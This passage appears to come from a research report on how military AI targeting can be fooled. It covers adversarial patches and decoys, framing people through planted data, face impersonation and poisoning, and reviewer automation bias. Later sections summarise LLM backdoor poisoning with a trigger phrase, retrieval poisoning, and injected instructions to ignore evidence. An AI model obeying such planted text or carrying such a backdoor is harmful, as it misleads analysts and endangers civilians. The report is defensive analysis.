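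Du and colleagues had the most favourable conditions for an attacker because they knew everything about the detector and designed each pattern for the street or car park where they would test it. Even so, lowering the detector's confidence does not always hide a car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5, a 25 per cent cut lowers the score to about 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. An 80 per cent cut lowers it to 0.18, and the detector misses the car.

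They also did not film the cars with a random pattern on the roof, so nobody can tell how much of the physical effect came from the design and how much from covering part of the car. In the digital tests, Woo and Lee found that a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and their designed pattern lowered it to 6. About 36 of the 50 points lost with the designed pattern therefore came from covering the roof with an unfamiliar pattern, although the share was smaller for patterns on the ground beside the car. This makes the Russian stripes look more sensible, because painting an unfamiliar pattern doesn't require knowledge of the model.

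Woo and Lee also give results for printed patches, but the numbers are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whose paper Woo and Lee cite in their table. These results should not count as a second successful field test.

Hartnett and colleagues drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres. They attached patches to the roof and placed others along the route. The patches failed in the drone footage, but in close-up phone pictures the printed patches made the model mark objects that were not there, so the patches themselves were not defective. The team suspected that size was the problem. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed the effect completely. However, the team had designed all but one of the patches without random changes of size or angle, so the result is better evidence about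 fragile patches than about the best ones available.

Their digital results also show how a patch could create a false target. With a model trained on drone pictures of military vehicles, the larger patch reduced average precision from 0.71 to 0.02. But average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles the model finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The model still found nearly as many real vehicles, but it also marked many that did not exist. No frame of the drone footage showed this happening, but if it worked from the air, it would waste the enemy's missiles or, in a town, could direct one at a civilian street.

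In the newest and smallest physical test, Shrestha and colleagues photographed die-cast models from distances that imitated a drone's height. The patch failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. Its true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row (0.867 to the power of 21). The researchers' simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, which is below that limit. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one test, the limit rises to about 35 per cent, so the patch may never work or may work fairly often.

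### Which threat has better evidence behind it

Decoys and ordinary camouflage are a better-documented threat than patterns tailored to fool a particular model. Armies use decoys and camouflage in large numbers, and Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, blamed camouflage for the targets that automatic targeting misses. Tailored patterns have been tested in small experiments, but their use in battle has not been confirmed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, stated in slides that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and it called the security risks of battlefield AI "unknown" (DARPA, 2025).

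Adversaries also have less reason to use tailored patterns when other methods of deception are available. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that hide objects from American military AI. They found many of these attacks impractical, partly because the attacker would have to know so much about the system, and pointed to established methods of deception that don't require that knowledge. A net over a tank hides it from people as well as detectors, while a patch designed for one detector may not work against another.

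This conclusion is less independent of the Jeep experiment than it seems, because five researchers worked on both. The lack of battlefield cases is also weak evidence. An army with a pattern that worked would keep it secret, and its enemy might never learn why a drone flew past a truck. Adversaries may also find it easier to learn about the model in future, since small drones carry their software and some crash without being destroyed.

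The reports from Ukraine and Iran are better evidence that armies use decoys, but they don't show that decoys fool AI, because none includes a record of what a program marked. They also contain little information about harm to civilians. A missile that hits a plywood radar in a field harms nobody, but one that hits a pickup with a mannequin in it beside a busy road might harm people nearby.

### What the defences can stop

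Using several kinds of sensor is the most direct defence against a cheap decoy. Lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, would show that a helicopter painted on concrete is flat, and a thermal camera would show that an unheated mannequin lacks body heat. How much the extra sensors help depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each detect 90 per cent of real vehicles and each mistake 30 per cent of decoys for real ones, and that their errors are independent. If the system requires a detection from both, it accepts only 9 per cent of decoys but also finds only 81 per cent of real vehicles. If a detection from either is enough, it finds 99 per cent of real vehicles but accepts 51 per cent of decoys.

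| The system marks an object if | Real vehicles marked | Decoys marked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The camera detects it | 90% | 30% |
| Both sensors detect it | 81% | 9% |
| Either sensor detects it | 99% | 51% |

A second sensor helps against decoys only if the system requires both sensors to agree, and the system then misses more real targets. A commander who worries about missing a missile launcher may prefer to accept a detection from either sensor, which makes decoys more effective than against a single camera. The sensors' errors also may not be independent, because a decoy with a heater inside can deceive both. Tailored patterns may also work across sensors. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) cites work from 2024 on a single patch for both visible and infrared cameras, and on a physical attack against radar recognition.

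Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to resist them. This can make the model harder to fool with the kinds of change it was trained on, but an enemy can use another kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed the available defences against attacks on AI and found that they lacked robust assurances, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

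Other defences look for the patch itself and remove it, or compare successive video frames to see whether a vehicle vanishes for no reason. Shrestha and colleagues discuss such methods, as do Woo and Lee, but neither team tested them. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that patterns designed for printing could be harder to find than the ones researchers normally use to test these defences, because they contain less fine detail. Humphreys says a person can easily recognise the striped trucks despite their paint, so human review is a defence, but only if someone looks at vehicles the software has not marked.

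Red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, can show whether any of this works in practice. DARPA is building one through its SABER programme, which combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. The test systems include ground vehicles with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team has to consider several sensors at once, and will receive different amounts of information about the systems to show how much an attacker's knowledge matters, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This is close to the test that the published experiments lack, but DARPA's public descriptions give the programme's aims and no results.

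SABER is right to include cyber attacks. National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker who already has access to a network will often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical than a mathematical one. For example, the attacker could change the data about a truck instead of painting the truck.

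## Can an adversary get an innocent person marked as a target?

To frame an innocent person, an adversary has to mislead an intelligence service, and the oldest method is to give its officers a false tip. False tips have probably led to American attacks on innocent people, although in the best-known airstrikes nobody has proved that the informant lied on purpose. Experiments also show that planted data can mislead the kinds of software that armed forces use, but there is no public case of anyone being framed that way.

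### Denouncing a rival

On 20 December 2001, American aircraft bombed a convoy in eastern Afghanistan and killed about 50 people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Liabilities of using Afghan informants*. Tribal leaders said the dead were elders on their way to Hamid Karzai's inauguration as the country's new leader. RFE/RL (2002) reports that, according to survivors, fighters under Padshah Khan Zadran, a rival commander and American ally, had stopped the convoy at a roadblock minutes before the bombing. The survivors alleged that he then told the Americans the convoy was carrying Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders.

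The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the region, insisted that the convoy was "a good target", though he promised an investigation. Zadran's brother told The Independent that nobody in the family had informed on the convoy and that the dead were bin Laden's fighters. American officials later conceded that their intelligence may have been faulty. The strike was therefore probably a mistake, but the claim that Zadran caused it deliberately depends on the accounts of the survivors, who were his enemies.

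The New York Times examined 11 places where airstrikes had killed as many as 400 Afghan civilians in the first half of 2002. It blamed the military's reliance on local informants, some of whom had lied to harm rivals. Others were honestly mistaken, so not all of those deaths resulted from deliberate lies.

The evidence of deliberate denunciation is better in Kandahar, because American soldiers admitted knowing about it. According to Gopal's *How to Create an Afghan Blackwater*, almost all the intelligence reports that special forces and the CIA read there in 2002 came from the network of one warlord, Gul Agha Sherzai. Former soldiers said they had informally agreed to let the local spy chief, a Sherzai ally, do as he liked in exchange for intelligence. A group of them wrote in a memoir that the spy chief's men had used joint operations to take revenge on people who had nothing to do with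 the mission.

One victim was Hajji Burget Khan, a tribal leader in his eighties who supported Karzai's government. American-led troops raided his home in May 2002 and shot him, and he died on the way to their base or in custody there. They also detained more than 50 men from his village and released them five days later. The accusations against him came almost entirely from Sherzai and his allies, who said, among other things, that he had been meeting senior Taliban leaders. He had met them, but he was trying to persuade them to support the new government. A contact network would have the same weakness, because it records that two people met but not why.

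### Azizabad

The fullest record of a suspected false tip is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010). ArmorGroup, a company guarding an airbase at Shindand in western Afghanistan, hired its local guards through two strongmen it called Mr White and Mr Pink. In December 2007 Mr Pink shot Mr White dead. Mr White's brother, Reza Khan, took over his business and continued the feud with Mr Pink.

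On 21 August 2008, two Afghan informants told an American sergeant that Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander already on the target list, would attend a meeting that night at Reza Khan's house in the village of Azizabad. They called again after dark to say that Sadeq had arrived. American and Afghan troops came under heavy fire as they approached, and a gunship and a drone then attacked the village. The US military's investigation put the dead at about 55 and classed 22 of them as militia fighters, while the United Nations reported about 90 civilian deaths. Reza Khan and seven of his guards died.

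Within days a manager at ArmorGroup's mine-clearance company wrote that the Americans' source was believed to be one of Mr Pink's men. Karzai's spokesman also blamed false information and a personal feud. Brigadier General Michael Callan, who led the American investigation, called such claims "disingenuous" and "without merit". In February 2009 an Afghan court nevertheless convicted Mr Pink of supplying the false information and sentenced him to death, but a later ruling overturned the verdict.

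The feud, the tip and the deaths are well established, but Mr Pink's part in the tip is not. Some evidence also suggests that the tip was true. Sadeq was Reza Khan's nephew, so a visit was plausible, and the sergeant had heard that Reza Khan gave money to Taliban commanders. Searchers found many weapons at the site. Reza Khan supplied armed guards, which could explain the rifles, but the anti-tank mines are harder to explain. One American officer thought that Sadeq wanted his uncle's help with a deal, perhaps to reconcile with the government, so even a true tip may have misrepresented the meeting.

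If the tip was a lie, it worked because the informants only had to report that a listed man was in Reza Khan's house. Getting Reza Khan himself listed would have been harder, because the sergeant could do nothing about the alleged payments to the Taliban when only one source reported them. In 2008, American troops nominated Mr Pink as a target after Reza Khan had told ArmorGroup that Mr Pink was "known Taliban". The coalition rejected the nomination because there was too little reporting from human sources to support it.

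### A deputy governor in Yemen

An informant can also mislead by leaving something out. On 24 May 2010, an American strike in Yemen killed Jaber al-Shabwani, the deputy governor of Marib province. He had been mediating between the government and al-Qaeda, whose local leader was his brother. Airwars estimates that the strike killed three to six civilians and one or two militants, so the Yemeni intelligence behind it may have been right that al-Qaeda members were there.

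Some American officials suspected that Yemen had deliberately not mentioned al-Shabwani, who had fallen out with the family of the president, Ali Abdullah Saleh. "We think we got played," one of them told The Wall Street Journal, according to Naharnet's *U.S. Officials Fear They were 'Played' in 2010 Yemen Strike*. Others doubted there was a plot, and an official involved in the operation admitted that the Americans did not really know who attended such meetings. Yemeni officials denied knowing that al-Shabwani was at this one. Newser's *US Thinks Saleh Tricked It Into Killing Rival* reports his father's response that they must have known, because the government had sent his son.

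There is stronger evidence that the American military did not know about the guests than that there was a Yemeni plot. But a plot would have been easy to hide, because everything in the tip could have been true. The strike also helped al-Qaeda, which used the civilian deaths as propaganda, and the United States did not strike in Yemen again for a year. An armed group could therefore have a reason to provoke such a mistake even without a grudge against the victim.

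### Planted links in a contact network

A liar has more places to plant evidence when software helps choose targets. In many network models, a person's score depends partly on his contacts, and in a very simple one it might be the average of their scores. Suppose a man has four contacts who score 0, and somebody creates links between him and three known militants who score 1. His score rises from 0 to 3/7, or 0.43. If he had 40 contacts who score 0, it would rise only to 3/43, or 0.07. Planted links therefore do the most damage to somebody with few recorded contacts, such as a displaced person with a new phone.

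An attacker could get an innocent person marked as a target without access to the software, by controlling a phone or account that the intelligence service already associates with a militant and connecting it with the victim. Officers and Israeli publications have described shared chat groups as one of the features Lavender uses, and Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* adds the use of a militant's former device. A civilian who acquires a second-hand phone could acquire this kind of link by accident.

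In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) tested how easily altered links could mislead a network model. In one test, the model classified scientific papers by subject in a network linked by citations. For each paper they targeted, the researchers could change as many links or words as the paper had links, plus two. When they altered the target paper directly, the share of targets classified correctly fell from about 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. When they altered only other papers, mostly the target's neighbours, the model still classified about two-thirds of targets correctly.

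A planted call resembles the direct attack, because it changes the victim's own record. But the researchers had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. They knew the network, and they could delete links as well as add them, whereas nobody outside the phone company can erase records of someone's calls. Their attack also counted as a success if the model chose any wrong subject, while somebody framing a civilian needs the model to make one particular mistake.

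### Counting one lie three times

Planted links are most dangerous when a program or an analyst treats each one as independent evidence. In an invented example, 2 per cent of the people under examination belong to an armed group, and an attacker plants three links on a civilian: a call, a shared chat group and a shared location. Each kind of link is eight times as common among members as among civilians, a likelihood ratio of 8.

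The rule for updating a probability is to convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 2 per cent gives odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. If the three links are independent, the calculation is:

0.0204 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 10.4

Odds of 10.4 to 1 are a probability of about 91 per cent. But the same person planted all three links, so they should count as at most one piece of evidence. Multiplying by 8 only once gives odds of 0.163 to 1, a probability of about 14 per cent.

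An analyst seldom knows that the links have one origin, but can allow for the possibility. Suppose that 40 per cent of members and 5 per cent of civilians have each kind of link, which gives the ratio of 8. Suppose also a 1 per cent chance that somebody would plant all three on a given man, whether or not he is a member. The probability of seeing all three is then 0.99 × 0.4³ + 0.01, or about 7.3 per cent, for a member, and 0.99 × 0.05³ + 0.01, or about 1.01 per cent, for a civilian. Allowing for planted links therefore reduces the combined likelihood ratio from 512 to about 7.

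| How the analyst treats the three links | Likelihood ratio | Probability of membership |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent and certainly genuine | 512 | 91% |
| One piece of evidence | 8 | 14% |
| Independent unless planted, with a 1% chance of planting | about 7 | 13% |
| Independent unless planted, with a 0.01% chance of planting | about 285 | 85% |

A 1 per cent chance of planting makes such a difference because only one civilian in 8,000 would have all three links by coincidence. At that rate, a civilian who has all three is much more likely to have been framed than to have them by chance. The last row shows that the correction is small if framing is very rare. Nobody knows how rare it is, and it must vary from place to place. In Kandahar in 2002, an estimate of one chance in 10,000 would have been far too low.

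People can mistake agreement between connected sources for independent confirmation even without software. The two informants at Azizabad worked together, so their agreement added little if one had misled the other or somebody had sent them both. Databases can make the mistake harder to notice, because one tip may appear in an interview report, a watch list and a summary, and a program that reads all three may count it three times. An analyst can correct for this only if the records show where each claim came from.

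### Borrowing somebody's face

A face-recognition program converts a photograph into a list of numbers and reports a match if that list is close enough to the list for a known person. An attacker can change his appearance so that the program matches him to the victim. If he then walks past a camera at a militant's house, the system records a visit that the victim never made.

To impersonate someone to a face-recognition system, an adversary needs photographs of the victim, access to a place with a camera and, for the most precise methods, knowledge of the recognition model. Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and colleagues (2016) had that knowledge when they printed patterned spectacle frames for *Accessorize to a Crime*. The patterns work much like the adversarial patches that researchers put on cars. The program identified one male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in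 about 88 per cent of images. Another researcher passed for the actor Clive Owen in only about 16 per cent. The program could recognise only ten people, and the researchers took the pictures indoors, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work against a camera in a street or on a drone.

An attacker with access to the database could more simply attach the victim's photograph to a militant's name. The program would then correctly match the victim to a false record, so more accurate matching would not help.

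Ordinary errors already cause some of the harm that an adversary could cause deliberately. According to the Lieber Institute, whistleblowers said that face recognition at Israeli checkpoints in Gaza had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. Nobody has suggested that an adversary caused those matches. But where false matches are common, an investigator has little reason to suspect that somebody arranged one.

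### Corrupting the examples

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. For a program that looks for fighters, the most valuable data are the labels on people the service already regards as fighters. An outsider cannot normally edit those files, but an informant can influence them by falsely denouncing someone. If officers believe him and add that person to the training examples, the lie casts suspicion on everyone who resembles that person, just as labelling some civil defence workers as militants casts suspicion on their colleagues.

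Suppose the service uses positive-unlabelled learning and has found one member in ten. A militia commander then falsely denounces 50 men from a rival clan of 2,000 people whose phone records look alike. The classifier learns that 2.5 per cent of people with this pattern have labels. Dividing by 0.1, the share of members with labels, gives everybody in the clan, including the 1,950 people he did not name, a 25 per cent probability of membership, even if none of them belongs to the group.

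Poisoning can also single out one individual. In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi, Huang, Najibi and colleagues (2018) attacked a program trained on 1,800 pictures to tell dogs from fish. To make the program misclassify a chosen test picture, they added one slightly altered picture to the training data. This worked for all 1,099 test pictures they tried, one at a time, and lowered the program's overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. The added picture looked normal and had the correct label, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong. However, the researchers knew the model and retrained only its last layer. When they retrained a whole network, one added picture was not enough.

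Language models learn from far more data, but a small number of bad documents can still change how they behave. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and added documents that taught each one to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learnt from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

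An attacker could supply 250 documents by publishing pages that a developer later collects for training. But the study tested whether the documents could make a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. It did not test whether so few documents could teach a model to accuse a particular man, and its models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about targeting, though it is a good reason not to rely on the size of the training data as a defence.

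### Writing for the machine that reads

An attacker can influence a language model more easily after training than during it, through the documents the model processes to answer a question. The attacker only has to place text where an intelligence service will collect it, such as in a public post, an intercepted message or a paper that soldiers may find in a house. When analysts use a language model to summarize such material, some of it may come from people who want to deceive them.

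These programs usually search an archive for passages relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from those passages. A planted text therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it and state the false answer clearly enough for the model to repeat it. Zou, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PoisonedRAG* by adding five false texts for each chosen question to an archive of millions of texts. The model gave the false answer about 90 per cent of the time.

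Those were general-knowledge questions, and the models are now several generations old, so the rate for a current system could be quite different. The attacker must also guess what an analyst will ask. This is fairly easy when the attack concerns a particular man, because an analyst who opens his file will probably ask who he is and whom he works with.

A planted text may also contain instructions, for example to ignore evidence that a man has left an armed group. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it, but that does not help when the text contains only false claims and no instructions. A summary can make those claims more persuasive by dropping details that would have raised doubts. It may also present five posts by one author to the analyst as "several sources report", which is the same error as with the three planted links.

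### Why bother with the software?

A sceptic can reasonably argue that few adversaries would try any of this, because armed forces keep the features and thresholds of their systems secret and their databases are hard to enter. Researchers can test many changes in an experiment and see how the score responds, but someone who plants a link in a real network never learns whether it changed the score. Giving a false tip is much easier and takes no knowledge of statistics. At Azizabad, the informants came to the sergeant on the day of the raid.

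Secrecy only partly protects these systems, because information about them gets out. Israeli officers described such tools in a book and a public lecture. Human Rights Watch found that data the Israeli military apparently published online by accident included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block of Gaza. These disclosures didn't reveal Lavender's formula, but anyone trying to frame a man can guess that contact with known militants will count against him. A rough guess may be enough when commanders have lowered the threshold for marking someone as a target.

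An ally can also get access much more easily than an enemy. Yemen supplied the intelligence for the strike that killed al-Shabwani, and Sherzai's network supplied nearly all the reports in Kandahar. A partner that provides phone records, photographs or watch lists can corrupt them without breaking into anything. As with human tips, the person most likely to frame somebody through software is therefore someone whose data the service already trusts.

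The sceptic's strongest point is that a false tip is easy to give, which probably explains why the historical cases involve informants rather than hackers. But an adversary could combine the two methods by having an informant denounce a man whose phone already has planted links to militants. An officer would then see that the computer's output matched the informant's report, and might mistake this for independent confirmation. Rules requiring a second source would then give less protection than they did when the coalition refused to list Mr Pink.

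### Why nobody might notice

No public case shows that anyone has manipulated an AI-assisted target list to get an innocent person attacked. That is some reassurance, but such cases would be hard to discover. A planted link and a coincidental one look the same in a file, so an investigator who found the mistake would probably call it an ordinary false positive. Outsiders rarely know which strikes used software, and they cannot examine the records behind a designation. The victim is often dead, and if analysts assess the strike using the same corrupted data, they will record him as a fighter and see no mistake to investigate.

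If investigators had a one-in-twenty chance of exposing each frame-up, there would be a 60 per cent chance that ten frame-ups had all stayed secret (0.95 to the power of ten). The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but Azizabad suggests that the true chance is low. It is still uncertain whether anybody lied there, although American officers knew the informants, a general investigated, an Afghan court held a trial and a Senate committee reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages on security contractors.

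## Does human review catch a wrong designation?

Human review catches some wrong designations, but no armed force has published how many. The limited evidence suggests that whether reviewers catch an error depends mostly on how much time they have and whether they can consult anything besides the file used to nominate the target.

### The 20-second check

Early in the Gaza war, Lavender's targets received the weakest human review that has been described publicly. The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had marked someone or examining the raw intelligence, according to a +972 Magazine report excerpted by Longreads. One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male, and, as quoted by the Lieber Institute, did "dozens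 of them every day".

The officers believed that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so a female target had to be a mistake. The check could catch those mistakes but not a civilian man. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and 15 of those 100 people are women, the check removes the 15 and leaves 85 mistakes among 985 targets. The share of wrong targets falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent.

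The Israeli military says its rules require an independent examination of each target, but officers under pressure to produce targets may not have followed those rules.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite *The Washington Post* and argue that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. However, the officer described how long the check usually took, and did not claim that the army had set a 20-second limit. Records of how long reviewers kept each file open could settle the matter, but the army has not released any.

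### How many hours review takes

Checking 1,000 targets takes under six hours at 20 seconds each and over 330 hours at 20 minutes each. The table also gives the totals for the 37,000 people Lavender marked.

| Time per target | 1,000 targets | 37,000 targets |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 206 hours |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 12,333 hours |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 74,000 hours |

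The Lieber Institute reports that Lavender produced its 37,000 recommendations within about six weeks. In that time, 30 analysts working ten hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on each person. That is a small team for an army at war, although Arabic-speaking analysts with the right access may have been scarce.

The officer's own figures also suggest that lack of time was not the whole explanation. Reviewing 36 targets at 20 seconds each takes 12 minutes. The officer may have spent the rest of the day on other parts of the strikes, such as finding the targets, but even five minutes per person would have taken only three hours.

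### Trusting a program too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without checking it. It can cause errors of commission, in which a reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a civilian as a target because the program marked him. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem because the program gave no alert. If some officers at CENTCOM assumed before the Minab strike that Maven would flag old intelligence, they made an error of omission.

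Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. This can also lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

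Improving a program can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a program is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who checks everything will usually find nothing wrong, and may stop checking.

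The 20-second check may have resulted from the army's procedures rather than from automation bias. The officers knew that about one in ten of Lavender's targets was wrong, and the army had approved the lists anyway. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's bias from procedures that require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy justifies. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little to fix such procedures, because the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them.

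### Identifying aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants looked at ten pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They had ten seconds for some pictures and seven for others.

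After most answers, the participant received advice. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The participant could then keep or change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, and that those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among people who knew more. Few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about it correctly.

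In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested for automation bias using only the easier pictures, which had enough detail for participants to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
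| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the more useful measure of automation bias, because the second also includes trials where the advice was correct. The estimates in the third row allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could be from about 4 to 12 per cent, but it is clearly below the public's.

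The cadets' training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their experiment cannot prove it. The public took the survey three years before the cadets and got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right. That is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but cadets differ from other students in many ways that the survey did not measure.

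The last row probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The cadets received AI advice in 516 trials, and that advice should have been correct in about half of them. If they failed to follow correct advice 229 times, they ignored it nearly nine times out of ten. Many of them had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

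The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the survey described the adviser as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Being more cautious about a less tested adviser helps only if the description is accurate, so it would not have helped with the Air Force's overconfident targeting program.

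### Simulated decisions to kill

Participants relied on AI much more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanoid robot, which was either in the room or on a screen. Each of the 12 trials went as follows:

1. The participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians.
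2. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer.
4. The participant decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Even so, when the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, close to chance.

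The participants kept some independent judgement. The published figures imply that they reversed about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. If they had reversed both equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. They were also less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified the people as civilians.

Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend to model how the military identifies targets. Their participants had to rely on their memory of an image they had seen for under a second, whereas those in the aircraft experiments could compare the picture with a guide. This may be the main reason the robot had so much more influence, but the rates are not directly comparable. Holbrook's figure is a share of disagreements, while the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for aircraft are shares of all trials with wrong advice, including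 those where the participant had already made the same mistake.

Another important difference from targeting is that participants in all three experiments gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas a targeting reviewer normally starts with a nomination. Such a reviewer has no earlier opinion to defend, so the experiments may underestimate the effect of a wrong nomination. But real reviewers may have hours instead of seconds, colleagues to ask and several sources to compare. They are also responsible for real deaths, which could make them more careful.

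People's statements about AI are a poor guide to what they will do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But they were explaining their views on a moral dilemma. A reviewer deciding whether a phone belongs to a fighter may see the question as technical and defer to the program.

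### What review leaves on the list

A review that catches many mistakes can still leave some on the list. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones. They would approve 905 nominations, of which 50 would be wrong.

| | Nominated | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct | 900 | 45 | 855 |
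| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 905 |

Of the 905 approved targets, 50 are wrong, or about 5.5 per cent. The general formula is:

share still wrong = w(1 − c) ÷ [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r)]

Here w is the share of nominations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, and r is the share of correct nominations they reject. If the reviewers caught 80 per cent of the wrong nominations instead of half, 2.3 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong. If they caught 20 per cent, 8.6 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong.

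Review cannot fix a very poor list. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, 90 per cent of the nominations from SKYNET's later version would be wrong. The same reviewers would then approve 450 wrong targets and 95 correct ones, so about 83 per cent of the approved list would be wrong. They would have to catch more than 99 per cent of the mistakes to get that down to 5.5 per cent.

In the first example, 45 of the 95 rejected designations were real targets. A commander who later learnt this might conclude that the reviewers were obstructing the campaign, even though they had halved the number of mistakes. The reviewers would then be under pressure to approve more designations.

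A high approval rate is also weak evidence about whether the review works. The reviewers in the table approved 90.5 per cent of nominations. If they had rejected the same number at random, the approval rate would have been identical, but 10 per cent of the approved targets would still have been wrong. A commander could test the review by adding files known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject.

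### Why the machine's own file is not enough

A reviewer who sees only the evidence the program used will miss many of its mistakes, even with plenty of time. The calls, journeys and contacts that led the program to mark a civilian as a target look suspicious to the reviewer for the same reasons.

Some mistakes show up in the file, as when a list of exam candidates contradicts the accusation. But if a phone is registered in the wrong man's name, or the photograph of a building is seven years old, the file may contain no contradiction. Suppose that only 30 of the 100 wrong nominations contain one. A perfect reader would catch those 30, but spending another hour on each file would not reveal the other 70. If the reviewer could also consult a separate source that exposes 60 per cent of the 70, the total caught would rise from 30 to 72.

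The score can also influence the reviewer. The Lieber Institute warns of anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first figure one sees. A reviewer who sees "94" at the top of a file may read an ambiguous phone call as incriminating. Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a judgement might help, but the participants in Holbrook's experiment made their own judgement before seeing the robot's and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed.

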